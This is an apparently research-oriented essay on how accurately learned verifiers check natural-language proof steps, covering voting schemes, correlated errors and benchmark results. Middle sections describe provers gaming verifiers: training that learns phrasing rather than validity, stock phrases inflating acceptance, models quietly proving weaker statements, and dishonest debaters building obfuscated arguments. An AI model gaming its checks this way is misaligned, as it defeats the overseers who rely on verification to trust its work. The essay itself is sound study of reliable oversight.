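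A generator that makes exactly one mistake in nearly every long proof would be unusual, but precision falls about as far if proofs contain many flaws and the verifier misses them together. For example, someone who misremembers a theorem and applies it ten times makes ten mistakes, and a verifier that accepts the same false version of the theorem will miss them all. The δ/*n* rule for *em* is therefore less safe than the δ/*n* rule for *f*, which holds whether or not the errors are independent.

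Some evidence suggests that flaws are not spread evenly. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, built a system that writes and checks proofs for research problems. They found that models tend to prove routine lemmas in excessive detail and then pass over the hardest point with a phrase such as "it is straightforward to verify". Such a proof may have 95 safe steps and five risky ones that are probably also the hardest to check, so those five matter more than the total number of steps.

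### Better generators leave harder flaws

Lowering *e* may raise *m*. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. These are miss rates for whole solutions, because the study counted a solution as wrong if its final answer was wrong. To keep the comparison fair, it used only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution.

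They concluded from reading examples that weak generators contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while a strong generator makes an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasons consistently from it. A separate model that examined more of the solutions also found fewer surface errors as generators improved.

Part of the benefit of a better generator therefore disappears. This verifier would let through fewer wrong solutions from Qwen3-32B than from Llama-3.1-8B only if Qwen3-32B wrote fewer than 39% as many. In another comparison, on moderately easy problems, Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B fell from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. An *m* measured on the mistakes of weak models is too optimistic for the proofs people most want checked.

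These models are old, but newer ones still miss subtle flaws. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. Nearly 90% of them were invalid because of bad reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, or a structural fault, such as an incomplete argument. The paper attributes the misses to flaws that are visible only in the argument as a whole. However, the benchmark's proofs are harder than average because its designers preferred ones on which a smaller model's repeated checks had disagreed.

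The generator and the verifier may also share blind spots. An and colleagues at first used one model for both jobs, in separate calls, and found that it often overlooked subtle flaws in its own proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found no convincing sign of this problem on propositional proofs. An and colleagues' finished system did much better. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. However, 17 successes are compatible with a precision as low as 84%, and several of the 17 presumably proved the same theorem, since the system solved only five of its 18 research problems.

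### Proofs written to pass

The miss rates above are averages over the mistakes that generators happen to make. A prover that searches for text the verifier accepts needs only one mistake that the verifier misses. If the verifier has a 10% chance of missing each flawed proof, independently of the others, a prover that submits 22 of them has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. With a miss rate of 1%, it needs 230 submissions for the same chance. A system that keeps sampling until something passes performs the same search, even without any intention to deceive, and this limits how accurate resampling can be.

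Training a generator against a verifier makes the search for flawed proofs that pass far more thorough. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to score well with a PRM. When they reworded its solutions, 43% of the gain in score vanished, so a good part of what the model had learned was phrasing. In another experiment the survey describes, even single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average rate of wrong acceptance to 81% for Llama-3-70B and 15% for GPT-4o.

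In research mathematics, the prover may change the problem. An and colleagues saw models strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion, or prove a special case and present it as the original theorem. Their verifier therefore compares the proved statement with the original word by word before checking any reasoning.

An average miss rate guarantees nothing against a prover that adapts. For a guarantee, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, require a limit on the chance that a check passes a false claim that holds for every strategy the prover might use and after every possible exchange. One way to get such a limit is to choose at random what to check. Their example is a conference schedule that must satisfy *J* requirements. If the schedule violates even one, a check of a randomly chosen requirement fails with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever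 the prover writes.

Random checking is inefficient when a single violation makes the claim false. With 100 requirements, it takes 299 random checks to push the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, even if every check is perfect. Checking each requirement once would take only 100. False alarms also add up, and at a rate of 0.1% per check, 299 checks reject a good schedule 26% of the time. If a bad schedule always violated at least ten of the 100 requirements, 29 checks would be enough. Random checking therefore saves work only when a false claim must be wrong in many places, whereas a single wrong step can invalidate a proof.

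In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover over several rounds, and in theory the chance of false acceptance shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that this guarantee doesn't carry over to ordinary language models, which have no such limit on their errors. In their experiments on very hard questions, with some weak pairs of models, the answers the verifier accepted were no more accurate than the ones it rejected, and sometimes less accurate.

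### Flaws that nobody can locate

A prover can also build an argument whose flaw it can't find itself. This problem comes from research on *debate*, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person judges. Barnes and Christiano tested the idea with human debaters in *Debate update* (2020), largely on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument.

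Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but has never been factored. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false. Anyone who could reliably identify the false claim could factor the number.

A second construction shows how thinly a flaw can be spread. To argue for a false statement *F*, choose some statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, and claim both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". If *A* is true, the second claim is false. If *A* is false, the first one is. So exactly one of the two is false, and nobody who is ignorant about *A* can tell which. Each claim can then be defended with two more of the same kind:

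- To defend *A*, choose a new statement *B* with a 50% chance of being true.
- Claim "*B* implies *A*" and "(*B* implies *A*) implies *A*". Together these do imply *A*.
- If *A* is true, both claims are true. If *A* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*.

After ten rounds, the bottom of the argument has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. A verifier with no information about *A*, *B* and the rest can do no better than to give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Those scores are perfectly calibrated. But multiplying them, as one does with a PRM's scores, gives a 37% chance that every claim is true, when the argument is certain to contain an error. The product is wrong because the claims aren't independent.

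A strict verifier can flag all 1,024 claims as unproved, because they are bare assertions. The construction is dangerous when a verifier passes claims because they are plausible. This is hard to avoid with ordinary mathematical prose, because authors constantly appeal to facts they expect the reader to accept, and demanding a proof of each would raise *f*. In the physics debates, the same difficulty worked against the honest debater. To favour that debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

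They concluded that one can trust a long argument if it is short enough that a search would find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws. They added that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters might as well write out their proofs in full and run a learned checker over them. This checker is again a process verifier, which helps only if it recognises the flaw when it reaches it.

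It is still unclear how often such arguments arise when nobody sets out to construct them. Irving, who helped invent the debate method, wrote in an online reply that later experiments on supervising AI had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem.

Theorists have made more progress, but it doesn't help much with proofs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into *q* subclaims, the opponent gives a probability for each, and the prover wins only by showing that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. If one subclaim is false and nobody knows which, the opponent gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false, which leaves the prover almost nothing to challenge.

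Honest provers can also lose, because the opponent can cast the same vague doubt on a correct argument. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being changed, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4 however many studies there are. A proof that needs all *q* of its steps has ρ = *q*, because making one randomly chosen step wrong changes each step with probability only 1/*q* but always invalidates the conclusion. This is the largest ρ possible, and the protocol saves work over reading the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than *q*.

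The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. The flaw was hard to see, and three researchers who are now co-authors found and repaired it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since given a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees, but it covers exactly the same class of stable problems.

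## Repeating and combining checks

A learned verifier samples its reasoning at random, so it can pass a step on one run and flag it on the next. An easy way to improve it is therefore to check every step several times and take the majority verdict. This works very well if the errors are independent from run to run.

Suppose each check has a 5% chance of being wrong, whether or not the step is correct. With one check per step, the verifier accepts a correct 100-step proof only 0.6% of the time. A majority of five checks is wrong only if at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

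$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2+5(0.05)^4(0.95)+(0.05)^5\approx 0.12\%.$$

| Votes per step | Error per step | Correct 100-step proofs accepted | Correct 1,000-step proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 3 | 0.7% | 48% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 89% | 31% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 98% | 82% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 99.7% | 97% |

Each extra pair of votes makes the error about six times smaller. In general, if a check is wrong with probability *p* and *p* is below one half, a majority of *r* checks is wrong with probability at most $[4p(1-p)]^{r/2}$, which falls exponentially as *r* grows. The δ/*n* rule asks for an error of at most δ/*n* per step, and the bound guarantees this once

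$$r \ge \frac{2\ln(n/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}} .$$

The number of votes per step therefore grows only with the logarithm of the length of the proof. For 95% acceptance with *p* = 5%, an exact calculation gives seven votes per step at 100 steps and nine at 1,000. It gives 21 at 17 million steps, the number of lines in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Voting helps only on steps where each check is right more often than not. If the verifier misses a subtle flaw 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine checks misses it 73% of the time. A verifier with a low average miss rate can still miss some flaws this often.

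### Rechecking only the suspicious steps

Giving every step the same number of votes wastes most of them. A proof is wrong if any step is wrong, so the verdict is the *OR* of *n* bits, one for each step, where a bit is 1 if its step is wrong. A verifier can misread any of these bits.

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, worked out how many noisy readings are needed to compute such functions with an error probability of at most δ. They assumed that readings are independent and each is right with some fixed probability above one half. Taking a majority vote on every bit uses on the order of *n* log(*n*/δ) readings. They proved that an OR needs only on the order of *n* log(1/δ), so the number of readings per bit doesn't have to grow with *n*. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because a bit with too few readings could be the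 only 1. Some other functions do need the extra log *n*, such as parity (whether the number of 1s is even), where a mistake about any bit in either direction changes the answer.

The saving is possible because the two kinds of error have different limits. The verifier only has to catch one wrong step to reject a flawed proof, so a miss rate of δ per step is low enough at any length. The false rejection rate per step still has to be near δ/*n*. The verifier can therefore pass a step on fairly weak evidence, but needs strong evidence to reject one. Few correct steps fail repeated checks, so few of them need many checks.

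The verifier with a 5% error rate can check a proof of 1,000 steps by checking each step repeatedly. It moves on to the next step when passes outnumber flags by two, and rejects the proof when flags outnumber passes by four. A correct step takes 2.2 checks on average and leads to rejection about once in 130,000 times. A wrong step is accepted 0.3% of the time. With about 2,200 checks in total, the verifier accepts 99.2% of correct proofs and rejects at least 99.7% of flawed ones. Majority voting needs 11 votes per step to match that acceptance rate, or about 6,300 checks in total even if voting on each step stops as soon as the outcome is certain.

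For a longer proof, the verifier only needs a larger margin of flags before it rejects. Raising the margin by one makes false rejections 19 times rarer and adds almost no checks, since correct steps rarely come close to being rejected. A margin of seven would be enough for the 17-million-line proof, and the verifier would still average 2.2 checks per line.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, later found the exact cost when δ is small. The best possible method needs an average of about

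$$\frac{n\ln(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

readings. With *p* = 5% and the 0.3% miss rate of the example, this is also 2.2 per step, so the simple rule is already about as cheap as any rule can be. Their own algorithm works in two stages. It reads every bit until it is fairly sure of each, then runs a more careful procedure on the few that seem to be 1.

### Five passes in a row

Systems that write olympiad proofs tend to hold a proof back if even one check finds a problem, which is a stricter rule than majority voting. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a model writes a solution, reviews it step by step, and lists its errors and gaps. The model then revises the solution and reviews it again. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes this review five times.

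Suppose that one pass accepts 20% of wrong proofs and rejects 5% of correct ones, and that passes are independent. If a proof is accepted only when five passes all accept it, the verifier accepts 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of wrong proofs, but rejects 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of correct ones. The last column of the table assumes that one candidate proof in five is correct.

| Rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Precision |
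|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 20% | 5% | 54% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 0.1% | 81% |
| All five must pass | 0.03% | 23% | 99.8% |

The 20% and 5% are only illustrative. Huang and Yang report no measured accuracy for their verifier because benchmarking it wasn't their aim. Their impression from long use is that it seldom misses a critical error, and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. They also say it sometimes reports a gap where a mathematician would see none. The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with each of three leading models of the time. That result depends on the whole cycle of writing and revising, so we can infer little from it about the five-pass rule by itself.

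A false rejection does less harm here than the table suggests, because it leads to another revision instead of the loss of the proof. An optional stage also removes spurious entries from the list of errors. If the model that wrote the solution disagrees with an objection, it is instructed to reword the passage to prevent the same misunderstanding.

Requiring a proof to pass every one of several checks makes a correct proof more likely to be rejected the longer it is. Five passes over a proof of *n* steps carry the same risk of false rejection as one pass over a proof of 5*n* steps. A verifier with a false rejection rate of 0.1% per step accepts a correct 100-step proof 90% of the time on one pass, but only 61% of the time on all five passes.

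### Checking the objections

Checking each objection before acting on it can reduce false alarms while keeping the strictness of unanimity. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They noticed that a verifier trained only to predict experts' scores could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting a flaw that didn't exist. So they trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score.

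They combined the two models to label new proofs for training:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a problem several times, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority of these assessments confirm it.
3. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided that enough valid analyses gave that score. If no analysis turns up a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1. Otherwise the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

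A single reading can therefore raise an objection, but a majority has to confirm it. As in the noisy-OR method, only what looks suspicious gets extra checking. Shao and colleagues also note that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one, so the second check should be more accurate than the first. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

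For the hardest problems, the standard was again strict unanimity, on a much larger scale. The model starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Every problem it fully solved, including five of the six at IMO 2025 and 11 of the 12 in the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, had a proof that passed all 64, and experts judged those proofs correct.

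If each check had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, such a proof would pass all 64 only 4% of the time. Either the false rejection rate on these proofs was well below 5% or the 64 checks tended to agree. The repeated revision probably helped too, since it favours proofs in which the verifier flags no problems.

### Pessimistic verification

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the one-objection rule with majority voting on a set of expert-graded olympiad proofs. Extra readings barely changed the performance of majority voting but kept improving that of the one-objection rule. They attribute this to the low chance that a single reading finds a given error. For example, if a verifier misses a flaw 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine readings is less likely to catch it than a single reading is. Under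 the one-objection rule, the flaw escapes only if all nine readings miss it, which has a 1% chance of happening.

Three ways of arranging the readings were tried. The *simple* version reads the whole proof several times. The *vertical* version splits the proof into short chunks and focuses one reading on each. The *progressive* version reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. It therefore catches obvious errors in one reading and closely inspects only the proofs that pass the earlier readings.

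With progressive checking, GPT-5-mini caught 82% of flawed proofs, up from about 66% with a single reading, but accepted 85% of correct proofs, down from 92%. Each flaw gets up to three readings, at three levels of detail. Three independent readings that each caught 66% of flaws would have missed only 4% of them, rather than the actual 18%. Some flaws may be visible only when the proof is read as a whole, but the readings also seem to have often missed the same flaws.

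Part of the drop in accepted proofs comes from grading errors. The researchers reviewed 20 of GPT-5-mini's false rejections by hand and concluded that the model had found a critical error the graders missed in ten cases, had found a minor error in six, and had raised nonsensical objections in four. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Letting any single reading reject a proof is much safer when the verifier's objections are usually sound.

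They also used the rule inside a system that writes and revises proofs. On the IMO 2025 problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with 12 readings of the whole proof, and 22 with progressive checking, which used about a quarter fewer tokens than the 12 readings. Four of the five points separating the two checking methods came from one problem, so their ranking is tentative.

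### Errors that repetition can't remove

These calculations assume that another check of the same step gives new evidence. Suppose the verifier always misjudges 1% of correct steps, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar convention. More votes won't correct these errors, even if they remove all the random ones. A correct 100-step proof contains no such step with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so no number of votes can raise the acceptance rate for correct proofs above that. Adaptive rechecking has the same limit, because each new check of a misjudged step repeats the mistake.

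The δ/*n* rule then applies to the share of steps that the verifier *always* gets wrong. For 95% acceptance at 100 steps, that share can be at most 0.05%, however many checks each step gets.

Unanimity is just as vulnerable to flaws that the verifier always misses. Suppose the verifier that accepts 20% of wrong proofs per pass accepts a quarter of those (5% of all wrong proofs) every time. Five passes then accept 5% of wrong proofs, about 150 times the 0.03% expected if the passes were independent. If the verifier also rejects the same 5% of correct proofs every time, five passes still reject only 5%, so unanimity rejects fewer correct proofs than the table suggests.

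Using *TCS-Bench*, a set of 300 theorems from theoretical computer science papers, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts a proof it wrote, its repeated verdicts all agree 93.4% of the time. This agreement is a problem because they also describe a model as a poor judge of its own proof, so many of the proofs it consistently accepts may be wrong. At least for this model, asking again after it has accepted its own proof yields very little new information.

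Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, measured more directly whether repeated checks agree. They had six models judge each expert-graded olympiad proof three times and recorded how often all three verdicts matched, which they call *self-consistency*. Small open models were at most about 10 percentage points less accurate than the best models, but up to 25 points less self-consistent.

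Low self-consistency has one advantage, because voting can remove errors that change from run to run. A verifier that makes the same mistakes every time is perfectly self-consistent but gains nothing from voting. When the researchers raised the number of runs from three to seven, unanimous agreement fell only slowly, as one would expect if the verdicts vary on a limited set of hard proofs and stay the same on the rest.

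### Different prompts

Asking the verifier a different question might catch mistakes that repeating the same question misses. Naik and colleagues had a coding agent search for prompts that each direct the verifier to one kind of fault. With one prompt, for example, the verifier checks the conditions of every theorem that the proof uses. With another, it tries to repair the proof and rejects it if it needs real changes. Using 12 prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B found the known error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest prompt alone. The combined figure is inflated because the agent had refined the prompts on these same proofs, but the result still shows that different prompts catch different errors.

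Some of these prompts rejected over a third of correct proofs, so requiring all of them to accept a proof would have been too strict. A second search produced a less strict set of 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones. The system accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it. This raised the small models' accuracy by up to 9.1 points and their self-consistency by up to 15.9 points, and brought some level with the best models.

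In the most useful comparison, which held the number of calls fixed, Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt 12 times with whichever voting threshold worked best. It was less accurate and less consistent than the mixed set. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did no better than an ordinary prompt. They attribute the gain to less correlated votes, and the comparison supports this, because the repeated prompt had the same number of votes as the mixed set and the merged prompt had the same instructions.

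### Different models

Another model is a more obvious source of fresh evidence. Paparas and colleagues had one model critique another's proof eight times and counted how often it judged the proof correct. These counts separated correct proofs from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.854 to 0.896. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct proof scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The system used the critiques to choose between two proofs, one from each model, and solved 71% of the problems, compared with 54% and 55% for the models alone. The exact percentages are uncertain because an automatic grader from the same family of models scored these results, and it agreed with experts on just over 90% of a separate set of proofs.

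But models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct (a miss, in the sense used here) if it had made the same mistake itself. The trend with accuracy suggests that better models alone won't remove the problem.

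Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel loses this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *k* judges with average correlation φ, it is

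$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi},$$

which comes to 2.2 for this panel. However many judges one adds, the result stays below 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if errors were independent. The panel did no better than its best member, and more sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss in another panel, where ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

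None of these panels judged proofs. Everyday sentences are often ambiguous, and Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Mathematical steps are usually less ambiguous, but the models have presumably learned their mathematics from many of the same textbooks and papers, and would share any convention or common mistake in them.

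The benefit of adding a second model depends on how many blind spots the two models share. Suppose each model always misjudges 1% of correct steps, and the system rejects a step only if both models flag it after voting. If their blind spots are unrelated, both models misjudge only 0.01% of correct steps, and the highest possible chance of accepting a correct 100-step proof rises from 37% to 99%. If they share half of their blind spots, it rises only to 61%. This rule also misses a flaw whenever either model misses it, so if each model always misses 1% of flaws, the pair misses between 1% and 2%.

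## How accurately current verifiers check natural-language steps

Repeating a check does not remove the errors that a verifier makes every time, and measuring how common these errors are requires comparing its verdicts with human labels. Several benchmarks now provide such labels for ordinary mathematical prose. On solutions of five to ten steps in these benchmarks, *f* is around 1% for good verifiers and *m* is roughly 10–25%.

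### What a ProcessBench score measures

ProcessBench, the source of the cosine example, contains solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Its problems come from a grade-school set (GSM8K), a competition set (MATH) and two olympiad-level sets (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who could see a reference solution. If the three disagreed about the first error, up to two more joined them, and the researchers discarded the solution if no three agreed. The solutions are short, with correct ones averaging 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench.

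A verifier has to name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Its score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1=\frac{2A_cA_w}{A_c+A_w}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of $A_c$, the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and $A_w$, the share of flawed solutions in which it locates the error at exactly the right step. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a verifier can't score well by accepting everything. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted at least 98% of the correct solutions in every set, but its average F1 was 6.7 out of 100 because it found almost no errors.

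Both accuracies describe whole solutions, so *f* can't be read directly from the score. If the verifier's errors are independent and occur at fixed rates, $A_c$ is $(1-f)^n$ and $A_w$ is $(1-f)^{j-1}(1-m)$, where *j* is the position of the first wrong step. A verifier with *f* = 1% and *m* = 10% would have an F1 of 90 if solutions had 7 steps and the incorrect ones first went wrong at step 4, but only 55 if they had 70 steps and the first wrong step was step 40.

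### Working back to a rate per step

The acceptance rate for correct solutions is enough for a rough estimate of *f*. With the mean length $\bar n$ in place of *n*,

$$f\approx 1-A_c^{1/\bar n}.$$

The table applies this to OpenAI's o1-mini, the best verifier in the 2024 tests by Zheng and colleagues, with an average F1 of 87.9.

| Problem set | Correct solutions accepted | Mean steps | Estimated *f* | Implied acceptance at 100 steps |
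|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.9% | 5.1 | 0.4% | 66% |
| MATH | 95.1% | 6.0 | 0.8% | 43% |
| OlympiadBench | 95.6% | 8.7 | 0.5% | 60% |
| Omni-MATH | 91.7% | 7.4 | 1.2% | 31% |

At these rates, o1-mini would accept 95% of correct solutions only up to about 12 steps on grade-school problems and about four on Omni-MATH.

The estimates are imprecise. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini rejected 20 of the 241 correct solutions, so its *f* could be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.7%. Using the mean length instead of the actual lengths also makes the estimate slightly too low. The bigger problem is in the last column, which assumes that a rate measured on seven steps still holds at 100. The ProofGrid results only partly supported that assumption.

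The same method gives a rough estimate of *m*. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini correctly identified the first wrong step in 74.8% of flawed solutions. The first error in these solutions mostly falls between the second and sixth steps. If we take the fourth step as typical, false alarms on earlier steps account for about three percentage points of the 25.2% failure rate, and *m* is about 23%.

### When most verdicts are right

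These models are old, and newer ones score near the maximum on one part of the test. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) scored verifiers on ProcessBench by three standards. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b judged correctly whether a solution contained an error 96.2% of the time. It was right to within one step 90.4% of the time, and exactly right 84.7% of the time. About half of the gap between 96.2% and 84.7% comes from answers that are off by one step, which may reflect how the solution was divided into steps as much as the verifier's judgment.

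Most of the models that reason at length scored above 90 for detecting that an error exists. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the age of the solutions, which came from models that did not reason at length before answering. Such models make more elementary mistakes.

Even a verifier that scores this high has a sizeable *f*. An accuracy of 96.2% means about 129 wrong verdicts on 3,400 solutions. Wu and colleagues also report an F1, which they compute from precision and recall on correct solutions. Together with the accuracy, it implies that gpt-oss-120b accepted about 1,060 of the 1,179 correct solutions, or 90%. Nearly all of its wrong verdicts were therefore false rejections, and its estimated *f* is about 1.5%. The verdicts were majority votes over eight runs, which should have removed much of the random error. Most of the remaining mismatches are consistent disagreements with the annotators,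 who may be wrong.

Wu and colleagues built a harder test, OPV-Bench, from about 2,200 solutions by stronger reasoning models to problems from school to undergraduate level. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, first condensed each solution into a linear argument without dead ends or recalculations, and experts then marked the first error. Without an answer key, gpt-oss-120b judged 75.6% of these solutions correctly and identified the exact step with the first error, or correctly reported no error, in 57.9%. Wu and colleagues' own 32-billion-parameter verifier, trained on the same kind of expert labels, reached 83.1% and 71.9%. Learning how that project's annotators marked errors probably gave it some advantage.

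Condensing a solution lowers *n*, which should help any verifier. But the verdict then applies to the summary, and a summariser that corrects a mistake without flagging it makes the original look sound. DeltaBench, another benchmark for locating errors, covers long chains of thought. Wang and colleagues cite it alongside ProcessBench as evidence that detecting errors in reasoning is still difficult, even for strong PRMs and prompted language models.

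The same model can have a different *f* depending on how it reads a solution. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 79% of correct GSM8K solutions when it judged each in one pass, and 95% when it checked them block by block. The estimated *f* falls from 4.5% to 0.9%. The model located about 80% of errors either way. However, the one-pass figures come from a public leaderboard, so other settings may also have differed. Llama-3.3-70B showed no such gain.

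### Step labels on olympiad proofs

The proofs in Hard2Verify are closer to the ones people want checked. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write the proofs, which average 9.3 steps. The 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees, needed about 90 minutes to grade a proof, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators labelled every step, so both of a verifier's error rates can be calculated directly.

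The last column of the table gives the *f* that one would estimate from the accepted proofs alone, as for ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Correct steps flagged | Wrong steps passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs accepted | *f* estimated from accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 21% | 6% | 86% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 21% | 9% | 81% | 2.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.5% | 38% | 20% | 88% | 1.4% |
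| o4-mini | 2.5% | 48% | 30% | 98% | 0.3% |

The two values of *f* differ by a factor of three to ten. If GPT-5 flagged each correct step independently with probability 5.7%, it would accept 59% of correct nine-step proofs, but it accepted 36 of 42 (86%).

The labelling rule probably explains much of this. The prompt told verifiers to mark every step that builds on an error as wrong, so one false alarm at step 3 can lead to several more. Other false alarms occur in flawed proofs, for example when a verifier places the error too early. A proof fails at the first false alarm, so the lower estimate better predicts whether it will pass. That estimate is imprecise, because 36 acceptances out of 42 are compatible with an *f* from 0.7% to 3.5%.

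Misses also cluster within proofs. A flawed proof in this set has about five wrong steps on average. If GPT-5 missed each one independently 21% of the time, it would miss all five about once in 2,000 proofs, but it accepted 6% of flawed proofs. Part of the difference is that some flawed proofs have only one or two wrong steps. In others, a verifier that accepts a mistake presumably also accepts the steps that follow from it.

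GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed proofs, but when Pandit and colleagues asked it for the first wrong step, it named the right one in only 63%. When they instead asked it to judge every step and took the first one it rejected as its answer, its F1 on this task rose from 69.7 to 75.7. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by ten points but lowered that of the weaker Seed-OSS-36B by nearly twelve.

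The false rejection rate also depends on which model wrote the proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 7% of the correct steps in its own proofs and 15% of those in GPT-5's. More reasoning per check helped more than additional checks did. High reasoning effort raised the smaller gpt-oss-20b's F1 on step verdicts from 59.7 to 70.9, while majority votes over up to 16 low-effort runs barely changed the score. This suggests that the model makes largely the same mistakes in each low-effort run.

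Process reward models (PRMs) did much worse than the best prompted language models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify, where it accepted 78% of wrong steps. PRMs seem to have improved slowly since then, at least on ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a new PRM, but a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM from early 2025 still has the best overall result in the paper's ProcessBench comparison.

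### Little evidence beyond ten steps

Guo and colleagues tested verifiers on solutions of 1 to 13 steps, with an average of five. Their step-by-step verifier, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an F1 of 83.4 overall, 85.0 on solutions of more than seven steps, and 85.7 on those of more than nine. When the same model judged each solution in one pass with the same checklist of error types, its F1 scores were 82.8, 83.3 and 66.7, respectively.

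Those figures suggest that separate checks stay more reliable as solutions get longer, but the evidence is weak. The scores that Guo and colleagues report for solutions of more than nine steps could all have come from a group with as few as four flawed solutions. Their F1 also treats flawed solutions as the positive class, so it rises with the share of flawed solutions even if *f* and *m* stay the same, and longer solutions are probably flawed more often.

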